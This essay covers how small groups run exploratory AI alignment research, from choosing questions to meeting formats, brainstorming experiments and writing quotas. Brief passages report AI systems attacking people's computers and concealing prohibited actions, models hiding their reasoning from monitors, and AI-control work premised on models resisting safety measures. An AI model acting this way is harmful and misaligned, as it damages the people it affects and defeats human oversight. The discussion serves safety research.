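# Organizing exploratory alignment research in small groups

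## Research without an agreed problem, and how to judge its results

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers start from the worry that a system may learn something other than what its builders meant to teach, and that this gap becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable and work with less supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of one AI company's team, gives the aim as understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Researchers use very different methods. Some change how models learn, some test how finished models behave, some look for mechanisms inside the networks, and a few study in the abstract what it means for a system to have a goal.

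Much alignment research begins with a settled question, such as whether a new training method makes a model lie less often. Exploratory research first has to find out which questions are worth asking. Some of it is done by small groups of about two to ten people who choose together what to study. They hold working meetings, read papers together, set themselves writing deadlines, take in newcomers, and occasionally drop one project for another. It is hard to tell which of these habits lead to results that other people later build on and which only keep the group busy, mainly because alignment researchers do not agree on what a good result would look like.

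### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Alignment researchers call a field without an agreed problem pre-paradigmatic, a term they take from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is first of all an achievement, a solution to a problem so impressive that other researchers copy its method. Those researchers come to share assumptions about which problems deserve attention, which methods are sound and what a solution looks like.

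Before a field has a paradigm, it consists of rival schools. Each builds from its own foundations, explains its favorite phenomena and treats the rest as side issues. Kuhn's example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One school took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic, another gave repulsion equal standing, and a third treated electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's theory won out because it could explain nearly all of these effects, and electricians could then stop arguing about first principles. Kuhn calls the research that follows "normal science" and compares it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher expects that a solution exists and that familiar methods will reach it. Normal science lasts until enough persistent anomalies accumulate to weaken researchers' confidence in the paradigm.

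A reader of an alignment paper often has to learn first what the author thinks the problem is. By contrast, in computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, a trained reader can see almost at once how a new paper contributes, and it hardly matters who wrote it. If the paper proves a lower bound or gives a faster algorithm, for example, the reader already knows why researchers in the field want such results.

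A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose members do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success, though they may agree in part. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), describes a cluster of phenomena and problems that most people in AI safety recognize. But they lack shared concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. This is why many of Dovetail's own research problems consist of finding a definition.

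### Choosing a question under deep uncertainty

Someone choosing an alignment question usually faces deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. Under ordinary risk, as in roulette, everyone knows both. The researcher has to guess what future AI systems will be like, which of their failures will matter, and whether an answer would arrive in time to be useful.

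Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes two approaches that rest on opposite assumptions. Teams at most AI companies practice what the reviewers call iterative alignment, which means repeatedly nudging a model toward better outputs. As the reviewers reconstruct the reasoning, this makes sense if models can't easily deceive people without earlier practice, and if useful abilities are harder to build than good behavior. Researchers in AI control instead assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively work against the safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of such systems anyway.

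A small calculation shows how much the choice of direction depends on the guess. Suppose deceptive models either show signs of deception early, with probability *p*, or do not. Direction A is worth 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. Direction B is worth 2 in the first and 6 in the second. The expected value of A is then 10*p*, and the expected value of B is 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*. A is better when *p* exceeds 3/7, about 0.43. A researcher who puts *p* at 0.7 picks A (7 against 3.2), and her colleague, who puts it at 0.2, picks B (5.2 against 2).

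Neither has made a mistake. If this were their only disagreement, evidence about *p* would eventually settle it. But a third colleague may object that the list leaves out the most likely world, and a fourth may object, correctly, that the values 10 and 6 are made up. Arguments about research priorities tend to go this way in practice, which is why two competent people can know all the same published results and still want to spend the next year on different things.

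### The uncertainty has lasted

Alignment research has grown without settling on an agreed problem. In the 2025 review, the third in an annual series, Arb Research sorted a year of technical safety work into about 70 agendas. An agenda is a connected set of directions with a stated reason why they would help solve the problem, and a direction is a question or approach that a group works on for weeks or months. The review links to some 800 papers and posts, up from roughly 300 the year before and 200 in 2023. Part of that increase comes from a more thorough search, and the reviewers estimate that the field itself grows by around 20% a year. Staffing is very uneven. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment and between 10 and 50 on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model.

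The reviewers keep having to revise their own categories, which is stronger evidence that the field lacks an agreed problem than the length of their list, since chemistry has plenty of specialties too. Their top-level division used to be between controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025 they replaced it with one between black-box work, which treats the model from outside, and white-box work, which looks at its internals. They tried having software derive the categories from the papers but disliked the results, and they expect to change the scheme again. They say some agendas are united by similar methods or aims, and others just by a circle of collaborators around a leader.

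The number 70 should be treated as approximate. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They say they mostly caught work on problems one can already write a paper about, so they probably undercounted exploratory research. Software also helped sort the material, and it made at least one bad mistake. A commenter from the company AE Studio found that three outputs listed under the company's entry had invented titles, though the links led to real work.

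Few agendas seem to end in a clear verdict. The review's "Graveyard", for agendas known to be inactive, has only two entries. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum author's dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, shows that most of 18 directions merged into something larger or went quiet. Reward modeling, for example, became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the now standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The early period contains only nine events, and the author warns that the counts reflect what he or she collected. Still, such a large shift means that people changed their view of what the subject was, although nobody had solved the earlier questions.

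The most recent pivot of this kind came on December 3, 2026, at Anthropic. For years, the main agenda of the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, was to understand those mechanisms fully by breaking a network into interpretable parts and describing how the parts together produce behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team had shifted substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing what models think at other levels of detail.

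Lindsey's reasons come from events outside the agenda. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and someone had to find out why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When models write down less of their reasoning, examining their internals becomes more urgent, whether or not anyone has a complete theory of them.

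Google DeepMind's team had made much the same move a year and two days earlier, when Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were pivoting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly on the path to safe AI, with experiments to measure progress. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, and that Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead.

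Two large teams have scaled back the goal of fully understanding neural networks, but Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is betting that it can be reached. Many researchers had come to believe in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, so nobody can interpret a neuron directly. The usual remedy is to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate how the network would look with those concepts separated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Chris Olah misread the best-known example of superposition, which they found in 2019. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in its size or training data. From preliminary checks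 of a modern language model, he estimates that only 2 to 4% of what its neurons do is not yet understood, whereas a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the exact figures depend on what one counts as a single job for a neuron. If he is right, the two teams scaled back their goal just as it was becoming achievable. Even people with money, computing power and years of experience in one subfield disagree about what to pursue, so a small group that cannot settle on a question need not blame inexperience.

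### The case for just solving problems

Some researchers think talk of paradigms does more harm than good. They advise solving the problems you see, and they can cite Kuhn in support. He argued that a paradigm wins because it solves a few problems that practitioners of every school already consider acute. Researchers don't arrive at one by explaining their frameworks to each other until the field settles on an average. A researcher should therefore find out what people in other camps think is important and solve one of those problems with her own camp's tools. Success would give them a reason to take her framework seriously.

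More radical skeptics set aside Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. His evidence is a set of case studies, and they want someone to define "paradigm" precisely enough to count paradigms, then check whether sciences since the 1960s have developed as he described. They also doubt that his account fits alignment. Physicists between paradigms may disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers mostly agree on the goal, an AI system that is good for people, and disagree about how to reach it. That would make the Apollo program a better model for alignment research than the early development of mechanics.

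I would put the weak spot in a different place from where defenders of Kuhn usually look.

The advice works when the problem is obvious, as it was for Anthropic's team when a model had attacked someone's computer and people needed to know why. It helps less when a group is still trying to find out what the problem is. Agreeing that the work should be "good for people" does not tell a group whether to choose iterative alignment or AI control, because both serve that goal.

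A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the opposite objection, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. The commenter imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict what their theories would change before they had the theories, and being allowed to pursue only plans that would pay off within ten years. But these examples are both people who succeeded. Plenty of others must have followed their curiosity just as freely and arrived nowhere.

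### Exploration, durable results and churn

Both sides are arguing about how to divide time between exploration and exploitation. A group explores when it tries out questions to see which are promising, and exploits when it works on the one that looks best so far. A group that only explores finishes nothing, but without exploring it may spend two years on the first idea that came along. Nanda and colleagues allow for both. Their focused projects start from a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real safety problem. Their exploratory projects start from curiosity, which they think can be very effective but can also lead into rabbit holes, so they recommend a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the insight is real.

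The check matters because exploratory research gives a group poor, slow feedback on whether its work is going well. An engineer finds out within seconds that a program has crashed, but a group that proposes a new definition of "goal" may wait years before anyone tries to use it.

Such a group hopes for a durable result: a concept, method, finding or refutation that people outside the group still use years later. A dead end also counts if it saves others the work, but for that the group has to write down what it tried, what success would have looked like and why it stopped. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's 2025 outputs includes a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, in which the team also announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. That report is as durable as a success if it leads other teams to skip or redesign the same experiments.

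Churn is repeated changes of direction that leave nothing the group or anyone else can reuse. To the group, it can feel just like healthy exploration. A group that changes direction three times in a year may still be doing well if each abandoned direction leaves a usable record. A group that keeps polishing one idea can also produce nothing useful.

Groups and funders have tried several practices to get more of the first and less of the second. A writing quota requires someone to finish or publish a fixed amount of text by a fixed time, whatever its quality. A mentorship program assigns newcomers to experienced researchers, usually for about three months. An own-agenda program, such as Refine, asks participants to form their own agenda instead of joining a mentor's. Comparing these practices requires a way to measure them, and the measure affects the work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability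 Trap* makes this complaint about the new interpretability agendas. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals spend extra effort doing so, then compete with black-box methods that avoid that effort, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, even if nobody understands the model any better.

### Four ways to judge a practice

The quickest way to judge results is to count outputs. Anyone can tally papers and posts the week a program ends, and a total of zero after a year is informative. But a count doesn't measure quality, so ten posts that restate the same confusion score higher than one proof that closes off a whole line of inquiry. Researchers also get no credit when they hold back an idea because it might speed up AI capabilities, as they sometimes do. The count is nearly worthless under a writing quota, because the organizers fixed it in advance.

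Organizers can instead ask the participants, who know things that nobody else does, such as whether the mentor turned up or whether the meetings left them less confused. But participants are also grateful, are often friends with the organizers, and may need a reference or a grant from them next year, so they can easily be too flattering. Dissatisfied participants also tend not to fill in the form. Longer accounts, like Thomas Kwa's of a year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include much that a score out of ten cannot. Asking outside experts is a partial remedy at best. In a field without shared standards, a researcher's reputation rests largely on the opinions of other researchers with good reputations, and these reputations can be unrelated to the quality of anyone's results.

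A third measure is what participants do later, which MATS, a mentorship program, tracks in its alumni surveys. Jobs are harder to fake than enthusiasm, but a program that admits the most promising tenth of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The program should therefore be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If 70% of alumni work in the field and 60% would have done so anyway, the program accounts for ten of every hundred alumni working there. Nobody can observe the 60% directly. The nearest substitute is to follow applicants who narrowly missed admission, but this still measures whether people get jobs in the field, not whether they produce results that anyone uses.

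Reuse by others is the closest measure of whether exploratory research was useful. People outside the group might adopt a concept, run the code, extend a proof, or drop a plan because of a refutation. This evidence often takes several years to appear, and by then the organizers have had to decide whether to run the program again. Reuse can also become hard to trace when an idea succeeds. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Over that period RLHF stopped being a safety topic and became ordinary machine learning practice, and its users have little reason to think about where it came from. Widely reused work can also be wrong. Superposition shaped years of other people's research, but if Cammarata is right, its best-known example was a mistake.

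In an invented example, twelve people join a three-month program with a quota of one post every two weeks. The organizers collect the following figures.

| Measure | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | End of program | 72 posts, every deadline met |
| Participants' ratings | End of program | 9.1 out of 10, from 11 replies |
| Later careers | Two years on | 9 of 12 work in alignment |
| Reuse by others | Four years on | 5 posts cited, all in reading lists; nobody has built on any of them |

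For the first two years this program looks excellent, and a funder would probably renew it. Then someone tracks down the twelve applicants who came closest to admission and finds that eight of them also work in alignment, which shrinks the program's apparent effect on careers to one person. With numbers this small, that could easily be chance. The posts also cover a new topic almost every two weeks, because that is enough time to introduce an idea but not to test it.

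But if one of the 72 posts described a failed attempt in enough detail that another team canceled the same experiment, that post would be a durable result. It would not show up in the table, because people seldom cite what persuaded them not to start a project.

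## Reading groups and working meetings

A small group usually starts with a regular meeting. The *Alignment Research Field Guide* gives detailed instructions for running one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, published the guide in 2019 with its MIRIx groups in mind. These were outside groups, in places such as Seattle and Vancouver, that worked on open problems while MIRI helped cover their basic expenses.

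People sometimes asked MIRI how anyone could do real research in one afternoon, when even a summer internship feels too short. MIRI replied that a person who can't make progress in five minutes can't make it in a million years either. This claim is too strong for work that needs a long experiment, but it fits exploratory research better, because you can quickly notice that you can't define a word you have been using.

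### One meeting, step by step

MIRI advises a founder to find one or two partners and try doing research with them a few times. A larger group has trouble agreeing on a direction, or even on an evening to meet. Once the partners enjoy working together, they invite three to six new people, and everyone elects a president at the first meeting with them. The president may have little to do, but it helps if one person has everybody's permission to set the agenda and choose between good options.

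The meeting then runs in cycles of about an hour:

1. Everyone names questions, topics and confusions, and someone writes them where all can see them.
2. People offer to start a group on a topic that excites them, and the others join one.
3. The groups talk for 45 minutes.
4. Everyone comes back together and spends a few minutes on what happened in each group.
5. After a break of five or ten minutes, people add new questions to the list and start again.

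The list is mainly for things people don't know how to do. Someone who can't think of any should say that she must then know how to solve the whole problem, explain the solution until she gets stuck, and use the place where she got stuck as her question.

During the 45 minutes, people first write down whatever they believe about the topic, without worrying whether it is true. Then they rework each claim until it is definitely true or false. Suppose someone writes that a chess program wants to win, and her partner asks what would be different if it didn't. They eventually reach a better claim, that if you force the program to make a bad move, its later moves still raise its chance of winning more than random moves would. They can test this claim, but it also reveals a new problem, because a table of memorized moves might pass the test too.

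MIRI thinks meaningful progress seems very difficult to people who measure themselves by objective outside standards, and tells them to rely on their own taste and curiosity. Nothing in this procedure would therefore show a group that its taste is poor. MIRI suggests some habits that would help: someone takes minutes, the group may stay near one topic for six months or a year, and anyone who reaches a concrete mathematical result writes it up properly. People outside the group benefit only from the write-up, and a group that enjoys its meetings can easily put it off.

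### Transmitter and receiver

MIRI found that its own research conversations went better when, in any five-minute stretch, two people did most of the talking. One, the transmitter, tries to convey something, such as a confusion or a chain of reasoning, and aims her explanation at the other, the receiver, who tries to understand it. MIRI thinks it is usually worse to discuss a topic at a level that four or five people can all follow.

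The receiver repeats the idea in other words, writes it on the whiteboard as formally as he can, and asks the transmitter to correct him. He also has to resist turning what she says into something he already knows, so he looks for at least two interpretations and asks a question that would distinguish them. For example, if she says that a model is hiding its goal, she may mean that the model knows its goal and withholds it, or only that nobody has found the goal inside the network yet. So he asks whether she expects the model to behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

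Anyone else present watches for places where the two misunderstand each other, or agree on something that neither understands. These listeners should say less than about 10% of the words, though one of them may take over a role after a good interjection. Peer tutoring, which the own-agenda program AFFINE uses, puts people in much the same two roles.

The receiver holds off on criticism until there is a firm proposal that seems to make sense. A new idea often starts as a false statement with a sound intuition behind it, and a critic who refutes the statement may lose the intuition too. MIRI therefore lets the transmitter make "totally fake" claims, as long as she keeps track of what prompted them. Even if the receiver sees a fatal flaw at this stage, his job is to find out what made the idea attractive.

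This rule could protect a vague idea forever, because nobody can say when the idea has become clear. The receiver's other tasks include asking what would follow if the idea were true, which helps with this problem. The question doesn't sound like an attack, and an absurd answer shows that the two of them made a mistake somewhere.

MIRI calls its models of group dynamics half-baked and bases them on its own experience of what works. Psychologists have tested some of the same habits on other subjects.

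### Thinking together and thinking alone

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on what others suggest, and criticize nothing. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately. They combined the lists from each set of four and removed duplicates. The people working separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas.

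*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments comparing people who brainstormed together with people who worked separately. Those working separately had more ideas in 18 experiments, and the other four were ties. All four ties involved pairs, as did only one of the other 18 experiments. This is consistent with MIRI's advice to start with one or two partners, though a tie only means that two people lose nothing by talking.

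In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 boys from a high school in Tübingen how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Each boy had 15 minutes, alone or in a group of four. The groups produced an average of 28 ideas across the two kinds of instructions they received, and four boys working alone produced about 75. The average idea was about equally original in both settings, so the boys working alone also had about three to four times as many good ideas.

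Laziness may have played a part, since nobody would know who had contributed what, but groups still lagged far behind people working alone when the experimenters announced that they would assess each person individually. In the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe found a bigger cause, which was having to wait while others spoke. They asked students in separate rooms how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Each room had a panel of lights that showed when one of the others was speaking, and some students were told to speak only when all the lights were off.

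| Setting | Had to wait while others spoke | Could hear the others | Ideas from four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.67 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106.00 |

With only 60 students, each row is an average of three groups of four, so the differences among the first three rows mean little, but the gap between those rows and the last two is much too large to dismiss. Waiting for a turn roughly halved the number of ideas, whether or not the students could hear what the others said. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so they weren't short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so while they wait they stop developing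 new ones.

Other psychologists later pooled the experiments and found that the loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. They blamed social pressure more than waiting, and the two sides argued about it in print. A few minutes of silent writing deals with both causes, so a research group doesn't need to settle the dispute.

Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment bears on MIRI's rule about criticism because it showed that people hold back ideas when they expect someone to rate them. Students working alone had far fewer ideas if they believed judges were listening behind a mirror, or that psychology classes would see a film of them. When the question was how to improve life in the suburbs, the average fell from about 63 ideas to 31 with judges and 37 with the film. The experimenters only counted these ideas, so nobody knows whether the missing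 ones were any good.

Newcomers may hold back ideas in groups that include well-known researchers. In a 1969 experiment, Collaros and Anderson told some people that everyone else in their group had brainstorming experience. Those people produced the fewest ideas and reported more reluctance to speak. They may have feared looking foolish or assumed that the experts would do better without them.

Diehl and Stroebe advise people to think alone first and meet afterward to discuss and evaluate. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) tested nearly the same approach and looked at the best ideas, which matter more to a research group than the average. Forty-four students from a product design course worked in groups of four under two methods. In the first, the group spent 30 minutes together inventing products for students. In the second, each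 person worked alone for 10 minutes before the group met for 20.

When their members had ten minutes alone, the groups produced about three times as many ideas, and panels of judges rated the average idea and the top five higher. Terwiesch and Girotra later discussed their research in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*. Girotra says there that the very best idea needs a pure brainstorming group, because its results vary more. The 2010 experiment found no reliable difference in how much quality varied, so it gives little support to that claim.

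Both kinds of group were bad at recognizing their best ideas. The correlation between a group's ranking of its own ideas and the judges' ranking stayed below 0.2. People's private rankings, made before the group met, predicted the judges' ratings better than the group's consensus did. Thinking alone produced a better list of ideas, but much of that advantage disappeared because the groups chose poorly from it. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, adds that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

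Before a MIRI-style meeting splits up, members could write their questions for ten minutes and mark their favorites before anyone speaks. Alternating between solitary and group work several times may be even better. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's a Better Way to Brainstorm* describes two small experiments by Paul Paulus and colleagues in which 57 employees of a technology company wrote ideas on slips of paper. In the second, people who alternated eight minutes of writing alone with three minutes of reading each other's slips had ideas at a 71% higher rate than people who wrote and passed slips throughout. Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team* quotes a later paper by Korde and Paulus in which alternation also produced the most ideas, across three experiments.

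The 45-minute conversation may still be useful, because its purpose is to make one unclear idea clear, and the experiments above mostly measured how many ideas people could list. Groups do better on tasks closer to MIRI's. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues with 108 students in groups of three, in which groups had advantages in combining ideas. In *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016), groups that developed an idea together received higher overall ratings than people who worked separately.

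Girotra and colleagues seem to disagree. They found that ideas that built on earlier ones were no better, and possibly worse. But they counted an idea as building on the previous one if it fell into the same categories, such as footwear or field sports, so a second kind of running shoe would count even if its inventor had ignored the first.

Defining agency is very different from the running shoe task in these experiments. Participants had half an hour at most and understood the problem from the start, while an alignment group may need several meetings before its members mean the same thing by a word. The experiments are most useful for the listing step, where the task is similar and the remedy takes ten minutes.

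### What examples do to ideas

MIRI also recommends that fewer than 50% of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than 33%, center on existing material. It worries that people who plan to study first and contribute later will never start contributing. There is always more to read, nobody can tell in advance how much is enough, and it is easy to keep deferring to people who have read more.

Design researchers have studied a related danger, which Jansson and Smith called fixation. In 1991 they gave engineers and engineering students problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants first saw a picture of an existing solution. *Idea fixation in design* recounts that many of these participants' designs copied features of the picture, including plainly bad ones. Telling people to avoid the problematic features did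 not reduce fixation.

The experiments were small. The measuring-cup experiment compared 16 students who saw an example with 15 who did not, and another involved 13 professional engineers, according to Edrawsoft's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the paper. Later researchers repeated the effect with similar problems, but not with every example. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes work by Purcell and colleagues, who found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own expertise. If the same holds for research, a machine learning engineer is more likely to fixate after reading another engineer's agenda than after reading a philosopher's.

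In *Fixation or inspiration*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. They found that people who saw examples had ideas in fewer categories and borrowed more from the examples, but their ideas were more novel on average. The more closely people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. Examples helped most when they were few and uncommon, and a single unusual example worked best. Sio and colleagues suggest that one such example leads people to search a remote area deeply instead of moving between familiar ones.

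Timing seems to matter too. In an online experiment with 97 people, those who asked for examples when they wanted them had the most novel ideas. Those who received examples at regular intervals had fewer ideas than people who saw none. This somewhat supports MIRI's advice to let your questions determine when you go back to the papers.

The harm from narrowing depends on what the group is doing. If it has already chosen a question, it probably needs to search one area deeply, but if it is still looking for a question, the categories nobody thought of may have been the valuable ones. The experiments provide little evidence about this second case because the designers were told what to design, such as a coffee cup, and didn't have to decide whether it was worth designing.

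### Reading groups and the case for reading first

Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents, read existing agendas together, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. Its members found that this also gave them a shared vocabulary. When one member said a direction wasn't neglected, the others knew what she was comparing it with. In biology, the summer phage course gave newcomers similar common ground through experiments rather than papers.

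Shared reading gives everyone in a group the same assumptions. Eight people who learn about superposition from the same three papers will probably all take it for granted, and if Cammarata's doubts about it are right, none of them is likely to notice. MIRI says it does not want a hundred bright people asking the same questions from the same assumptions.

Members can reduce this risk by reading some different papers. If six people each read two shared papers and three that no one else reads, the group covers 20 papers instead of five and still has two that everyone can argue about. Each person then explains their three papers to the others, who can't simply agree from memory.

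Structured courses replace the group's own choices with a syllabus. BlueDot Impact, for instance, runs courses in which newcomers work through assigned readings and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. This is an efficient way to learn what people in the field are talking about. But when many groups follow one syllabus, the same assumptions spread across all of them, and whoever writes the syllabus strongly influences which questions newcomers think exist.

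As with mentorship programs, completion rates and later jobs can't show whether such a course makes people better at exploratory research. A more informative test would have half the admitted applicants spend their first two weeks on their own questions while the rest start on the syllabus. Once both groups had finished the readings, outside researchers could compare the questions participants wanted to pursue, without knowing which group each participant had been in.

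The best argument for reading first is that it can rule out a bad idea quickly. A group without the background can spend months on a problem that someone has already solved, or on one whose obvious solution failed years ago. MIRI accepts that reading is useful and objects mainly to reading for its own sake. It prefers that researchers write down their first five ideas, even if they are sure the ideas are wrong, try to make them work, and read when they find out what they are missing.

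Writing before reading fits the design experiments fairly well. Someone who first writes down her own view of a problem has a record of what she thought before the papers influenced her. She can later check whether she dropped an idea because a paper refuted it or only because no paper mentioned it. Jansson and Smith's participants copied bad features of the examples even after a warning, so a careful reader may need these notes too.

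### How two groups chose a first direction

Aether's members began working full-time in May 2025 and spent two weeks deciding what to do. They read existing agendas and recent papers, brainstormed projects and tried some out in code. They also listed as many problems and approaches in AI safety as they could in two hours, then spent another hour mapping who was working on what. They spent about three hours on the group's purpose and its goals for the next six months, and 90 minutes on how to do good research.

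Early on, the group had to choose between quickly picking one or two promising projects and keeping a broad agenda open while they ran experiments across it. They kept it open because they had several good ideas and couldn't tell which was best just by thinking about them. Trying things out took longer than they expected. For example, they wanted to use a one-day hackathon to train a model to disguise its reasoning, so that they could study how to prevent this. They spent much of the day on software packages and version control, and gave the project three more mornings in the second week.

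Looking back, they think they kept too many projects alive for too long and ran too few experiments to find out which to drop. They also planned weekly sessions to ask their peers research questions, but later held them less often because they weren't reliably useful. A weekly two-hour reading group with participants in the MATS mentorship program has lasted longer, and they call it quite productive.

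The two weeks led to an agenda on how to keep AI agents' written reasoning easy to monitor, which the group later said still described their focus well. They then published a post on "extract-and-evaluate" monitoring, which they found could substantially improve monitors that read such reasoning. They also announced a taxonomy that outsiders could reuse, covering the ways models might reason without showing it.

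None of this shows that the kickoff weeks caused the results. Aether's members and advisers were already excited about a few monitoring projects before the first day, and might have chosen one of them after a short conversation. The group's six-month goals included one or two conference papers, regular posts and a reputation for being productive. These are sensible for people who need funding, but the group could meet all of them without producing anything that others build on.

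Garrett, Chu and Johannes met in an early round of MATS, where they worked with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and went through three projects in three weeks. To find a project, they drew a search tree. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and drew an arrow down to each problem that makes it hard. Under each of those, they wrote the problems they would have to solve first, and so on. One branch might run from alignment to "we can't tell what a model wants", then to "we don't know what wanting is".

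Each of the three made a tree alone. They merged the trees and looked for broad problems that many branches had in common, then extended the merged tree separately and merged again. A similar alternation of solitary and group work did well in the brainstorming experiments. One recurring problem was that nobody had an exact definition of important concepts such as agency, optimization or value. So their first project was to find a general method for making intuitive concepts precise, which they would practice on easy concepts such as roundness.

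Wentworth told them it was the best project he had heard yet. They were excited, but soon dropped it after reading E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability theory and talking to another researcher. In an encoded footnote, they explain that he praised the project because it was among the first he had looked at and the others were even worse.

Their second project was a better version of information theory. It ended when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment, and they didn't have a good one.

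The tree worked, in a sense, since it revealed a problem that many other problems depend on. But it could not show whether three newcomers had any way to make progress on that problem. They had planned to test their method by having people use it to define toy concepts, and later decided that research that looks a lot like psychology and academic philosophy is probably on the wrong track. That rule seems too broad, since much of what is missing in alignment is definitions. Their narrower complaint, that they would have learned very little from the test about whether they were making progress, is more convincing.

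They had also built the tree without reading earlier alignment research, to avoid getting attached to other people's ideas. In hindsight they thought the tree would have been better if it had included obstacles that researchers had actually run into. They tentatively advise making one tree before reading other people's work and another afterward. The second tree can include the known obstacles, and comparing the two shows which of your own problems disappeared after you read about other people's concerns.

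They also gave up looking for the single most important problem, because nobody could identify it without doing some research first. They now recommend collecting several very important problems and starting on whichever one you have a clever idea for. Their third project began this way, with a plan to compare a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward and seems to make them act more like agents.

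A commenter objected that Garrett and colleagues would never find agency among all the other changes, since nobody could yet define it well enough to recognize it, and suggested starting with much smaller models. They still believed they could learn something without an exact definition, for example by restoring parts of the network to their old values and watching how the model's behavior changed, but they agreed to try smaller models first.

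## Writing quotas and publication deadlines

A group that keeps putting off its write-ups can set itself a writing quota with a deadline. The deadline is supposed to improve the ideas as well as get them written down.

Suppose a researcher believes that reinforcement learning makes language models more like agents. She can discuss this belief for a year without anyone asking her to define it. If she has to publish by Friday, she must decide what "more like agents" means and how to detect it. She may end up with a smaller claim, that a model returns to an interrupted task more often after training than before. On Saturday a reader points out that the training included interrupted tasks, so the model may have learned only that one habit. She learns of this problem before spending three months on experiments.

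A quota should also lower the stakes of being wrong in public, because readers expect less of the fourth post in a week. Each post matters a lot to someone who publishes once a year, so she will probably polish it until nothing in it could embarrass her, a habit that the alignment company Conjecture later regretted.

A writing quota doesn't guarantee precise writing or criticism, because researchers can meet it with five hundred vague words and their posts may go unread.

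### Boice's experiments with academics

People who recommend regular writing usually cite the psychologist Robert Boice. In 1983 he published an experiment with 27 academics who complained of trouble finishing their writing projects. They met the experimenter once a week and reported how many pages and how many new, useful ideas they had produced.

Nine of them agreed to do no inessential writing for ten weeks. Another nine scheduled five sessions a week. At first they wrote only when they felt like it, and later they wrote every day with no set amount. The remaining nine also began by writing when they felt like it, but then promised to write three pages per session. On any day they fell short, they had to give $15 to an organization they despised.

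Krashen (2002), in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*, read the numbers of ideas off Boice's graph and compared them with the numbers of pages.

| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no writing | 0.1–0.2 | 0.06–0.09 | – |
| Writing when they felt like it | 0.3–0.4 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.8 |
| Writing daily, no quota | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Three pages or a $15 penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

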